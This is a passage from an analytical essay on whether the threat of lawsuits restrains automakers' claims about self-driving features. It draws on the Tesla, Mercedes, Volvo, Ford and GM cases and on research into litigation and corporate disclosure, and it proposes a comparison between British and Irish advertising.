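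A lawyer would have advised Tesla to say nothing. When Musk spoke frankly about Hardware 3 in April, lawyers for a Kentucky owner quoted him in a complaint two months later, and any new answer could have been used in the same case. Tesla may also have had no plan to announce. Either way, owners did not get this forecast, which they probably needed more than the one about robotaxis.

### The Mercedes-Benz advertisement

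Mercedes-Benz's television advertisement for the 2017 E-Class is a clearer test because the company responded so soon after the complaint. On 27 July 2016, several consumer and safety groups wrote to the FTC. Their central point, repeated in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Calls on FTC to Investigate Mercedes E-Class Ad* (2016), was that the advertisement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking the car was self-driving. According to Consumer Reports' *Hitting the Brakes on Confusing Car Claims*, Mercedes withdrew the campaign the next day.

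According to Gardner Business Media's *Mercedes Drops TV Ad About Self-Driving Features*, a fine-print disclaimer at the end of the advertisement stated, "Vehicle cannot drive itself, but has automated driving features." The disclaimer contradicts the main message, so under the FTC's guidance it would do little to keep the advertisement from being deceptive. Consumer Reports had tested the car and found that it headed off the road on a gently curving exit ramp when the testers misused the system.

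Reuters' *Mercedes pulls U.S. ad touting self-driving car* (2016) reported that Mercedes denied the advertisement was misleading. *“The Future” isn’t here so don’t call it self-driving when it’s not* (2016) quotes Mercedes spokeswoman Donna Boland, who said the company withdrew it because it did not want "any potential confusion in the marketplace" to distract from the car's safety improvements.

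No court or agency could have ruled within a day, so Mercedes acted on the prospect of trouble, which included bad publicity as well as an FTC case. The public had learned only four weeks earlier of Joshua Brown's death in a Tesla on Autopilot, and no luxury carmaker would have wanted to be associated with that story. The complaint to the FTC probably mattered partly because it was reported in the news.

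Mercedes also changed its print advertisements instead of abandoning them, and it kept the system's name, Drive Pilot. It later gave the same name to the motorway system that regulators approved at Level 3. A driver who remembers the 2016 car might understandably not know that the newer Drive Pilot, unlike the old one, can operate without constant supervision under set conditions.

### Promises to accept liability

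An automaker can also make its claims more believable by promising to pay if they prove wrong. In October 2015 Håkan Samuelsson, then chief executive of Volvo Cars, said Volvo would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. He was urging the American government to write national rules for automated driving and wanted to show that uncertainty about liability was no reason for delay.

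The pledge is admirably clear, and a company that expected its cars to crash often would be foolish to make it. But it applies only to cars with an autonomous mode, and ten years later Volvo was still not selling such a car, so the pledge had cost it nothing. The pledge also included no date for the car's arrival, so a buyer disappointed by the delay could not have claimed anything under it.

In 2022, Mercedes-Benz representatives told American motoring journalists that the driver would not be legally responsible while Drive Pilot, its automated driving system, was driving. The company later made a narrower commitment, saying it would stand behind the product if the driver had followed the manual and the system had failed to work as designed. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that this amounts to little more than the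 product liability a manufacturer already has. The later commitment might not cover a crash in which Drive Pilot worked as designed but drove badly.

Lawyers appear to have narrowed the claim, though Mercedes hasn't said so. The narrower claim is more accurate but less reassuring to drivers deciding whether to read in a traffic jam.

Tesla takes the opposite position for its supervised system. It tells owners on its support page, "You are responsible for the speed and control of your vehicle at all times".

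### How Ford and GM talk about now and later

Ford describes its present system with some care. *Designed for Trust* (2026), written by the teams behind BlueCruise, says that it is "not a self-driving or crash avoidance system" and that Ford made "deliberate" marketing choices to keep it easy to understand. Ford's sales page is more casual. It gives reasons why buyers will "barely have to lift a finger", with an asterisk, and invites them to "Share the Drive From Coast to Coast". Further down, it adds that BlueCruise "is not full self-driving technology", a phrase that recalls the name of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system.

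Federal regulators had been investigating BlueCruise since 2024, after two fatal crashes, so Ford had legal reasons to stress the driver's role. It also had a commercial reason, since caution can be a selling point, particularly when a company's best-known rival has been losing cases about exaggeration. In the same post, Ford contrasts itself with unnamed competitors that test new features on their customers.

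Ford makes less careful claims about the future. In a post that Ford published in January 2026, Doug Field, its chief of electric vehicles, digital and design, wrote that "L3 eyes-off driving will be road ready in 2028" (Ford, 2026). He attached no condition about technology or regulators. However, "road ready" does not necessarily mean that customers will be able to buy the system by then.

Ford has missed a date like this before. According to Carscoops, the company expected in 2016 to skip Level 3 and put Level 4 cars into commercial service by 2021. Ford had not sold the technology to drivers as an upgrade, so nobody could ask for a refund when the date passed. That may be why its executives are still comfortable giving target years.

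GM (2025) was similarly confident when it announced its own 2028 system, but it included a little more small print. In a footnote, it made availability and permitted use depend on the state. It mentioned regulation there, but not the possibility that development will take longer than planned. GM promised that a turquoise light will show drivers when it is "safe to sit back, read, or catch up on messages". In a second footnote, it told drivers to pay attention when using Super Cruise, its current system.

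The timing of these forecasts suggests that litigation does not keep automakers from making them. GM made its announcement in October 2025, two months after the $243 million verdict in *Benavides* and seven months after a judge let investors pursue claims over its robotaxi company. Ford followed in January 2026. If large awards deterred automakers from naming dates, GM and Ford should have been among the first to stop.

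But the forecasts carry little legal risk, because they concern cars that neither GM nor Ford has sold. The test for a chilling effect would be whether either company offers to sell today's customers an eyes-off upgrade before it is available. Neither has done so, and the experience of Tesla's buyers is one good reason not to.

### The same product in three documents

Companies that face several kinds of plaintiff tend to write differently for each audience. Tesla's description of its supervised software shows the differences:

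- On its support page, Tesla tells buyers that the system "can drive your Tesla vehicle almost anywhere" under their supervision.
- In the owner's manual, it warns that the system "requires a fully attentive driver".
- In its annual report for 2025, it warns investors that changes to its cars may not perform as forecast on time, "or at all".

These sentences are consistent, because a system can drive almost anywhere, need a watchful driver and improve more slowly than planned. But the plainest statement about delay goes to investors, and the 1995 safe harbour makes such warnings most useful as a defence against investors' lawsuits.

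Ford repeats its warning more. Its sales page, its owner-support page and the notes in its *Software Update* all tell drivers to stay attentive and be ready to take control, and the last two share almost identical fine print. But the support page opens with "true hands-free driving", so the sales message appears as widely as the warning.

### What research on investor forecasts has found

Nobody seems to have measured how lawsuits affect advertising about self-driving. The closest research is on what companies tell investors about future earnings, and its results conflict.

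Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, studied the earnings disclosures of 93 randomly chosen NASDAQ companies between 1981 and 1990. Companies warned investors in advance of large negative surprises about 25% of the time, compared with under 10% for other earnings announcements. Skinner's explanation was partly that the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose bad news sooner, because withholding it lets more people buy shares at inflated prices and so increases the damages the company may have to pay.

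*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) compared forecasts by 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies before and after the 1995 law that created the safe harbour. After the law passed, more companies published earnings and sales forecasts, and they published more of them. The increase was larger among companies that had faced a higher risk of lawsuits, which makes it less likely that the technology boom explains the whole result. The study did not find that the extra forecasts were of lower quality, which strengthens the case for protecting forecasts.

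Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies named in 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies gave investors less information after being sued, even though the safe harbour was already in force. The lawsuits may not fully explain this, because investors usually sue after a share price has collapsed, and managers whose business has just become unpredictable have another reason to stop forecasting.

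Later studies have tried to avoid this problem by using changes in the law that no single company chose. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) examined state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. States adopted these laws in different years, so the study could compare companies that had just gained protection with companies that had not. The protected companies issued more earnings forecasts. But *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) studied three other legal events and found that companies published fewer forecasts when their risk of being sued fell and more when it rose.

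These results are easier to reconcile if the threat of a lawsuit makes it riskier both to publish optimistic forecasts and to conceal bad news. Which effect is stronger depends on the kind of lawsuit and on what the company could disclose.

### Why advertising may be different

Skinner's mechanism depends on a deadline. A public company has to report its earnings every quarter, so its managers can only choose whether to reveal bad news a little early. An automaker doesn't have to report each quarter how close its cars are to driving themselves, so bad news about the software can stay inside the company for years, as it may have with Hardware 3.

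Companies also limit damages differently in investor and consumer cases. A company that misled investors has to tell the market the truth before the share price can adjust, so investor litigation can reward it for admitting the problem early. A company that misled car buyers can delete the statement from its website, and people who buy the car afterwards will have no claim based on it. That is roughly what happened with the Hardware Statement. Consumer litigation may therefore reward companies for removing a statement quietly.

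Automakers also have more to gain from advertising than from earnings forecasts. An accurate forecast may slightly improve a company's reputation with analysts, but an exciting claim about self-driving can sell thousands of expensive packages. An automaker should therefore be willing to take more legal risk in its advertising than in its forecasts. The safe harbour that increased forecasting in 1996 does not protect companies from lawsuits by customers, so the effect of similar protection on advertising is untested.

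A claim that a car has "the hardware needed for full self-driving" is also harder to score than an earnings forecast, which researchers can compare with the actual figure to the cent. Most of these studies count formal announcements, so they would miss a company that replaced a press release with a remark on a podcast.

### Other reasons for restraint

Companies may stop promising self-driving cars for reasons other than the threat of litigation, such as no longer expecting to build them. Reuters reported that Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had shelved its Level 3 programme because of high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand (Claims Journal, *Ford Will Offer Its First Eyes-Off Driver-Assistance System in 2028*, 2026).

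The engineering reasons for caution are also better known than they were in 2016. *GM Plans to Bring Eyes-Off Driving to the Escalade IQ in 2028* (Jennings, 2026) reports GM's explanation of why letting a driver look away requires lidar, overlapping sensors, backup controls and much deeper testing. A company that has worked through these requirements will probably make more modest claims than Tesla did in 2016, regardless of legal advice.

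When an automaker says little about future self-driving capability, its other actions can help show whether it fears lawsuits or doubts the technology. A company that fears only lawsuits would likely keep hiring, testing and applying for permits, while one that doubts the technology would likely cut the budget and reassign the engineers, as Stellantis apparently did. Outsiders can see some of this in job advertisements and regulators' records.

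Regulators who approve products can also restrain what automakers say, as the name change in Europe showed. 刘 reports that Tesla also changed the Chinese name to one that means "Tesla Assisted Driving" but kept the price at 64,000 yuan, and that it was waiting for official approval in China too. Tesla still uses "Full Self-Driving" in the American name despite years of lawsuits there. But one company in so few markets is too little evidence to conclude that the need for approval always matters more than the threat of damages.

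### A comparison that could isolate the effect

Britain's word ban, which takes effect in January 2027, offers a good opportunity to test whether legal risk changes what automakers say. Many automakers sell the same cars in Britain and Ireland and advertise them in the same language, but the ban will apply only in Britain. Researchers could save each maker's British and Irish websites before and after the ban takes effect and compare them.

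Suppose, with invented numbers, that claims about future self-driving on ten automakers' British pages fall from 40 before the ban to 15 afterwards, while those on their Irish pages fall from 40 to 30. The Irish decline of 10 would reflect whatever else changed, such as technical doubts or a scandal, so the ban would account for about 15 of the 25 claims lost in Britain. The researchers would also have to follow each claim until its date passed to see whether the ban had removed false claims, as intended, or honest ones, which would be a drawback.

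This would measure the effect of a criminal ban, not of lawsuits. To study lawsuits, researchers could use the LoSavio class, which Lin certified in August 2025 and the Ninth Circuit undid in October 2026. The threat of class actions rose and then fell, mostly for companies that sell directly through their own websites, such as Tesla, Rivian and Lucid. If class actions restrain advertising, these companies should have become more careful between the two rulings relative to Ford and GM, which sell mainly through dealers, and should become bolder in 2027.

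The study would need to cover executives' speeches, interviews and posts as well as websites. Otherwise it would count a forecast that moved from a product page to a shareholder meeting as abandoned. Because the *Benavides* verdict came in the same month as Lin's order and also named Tesla, the researchers should check whether their result holds without Tesla.
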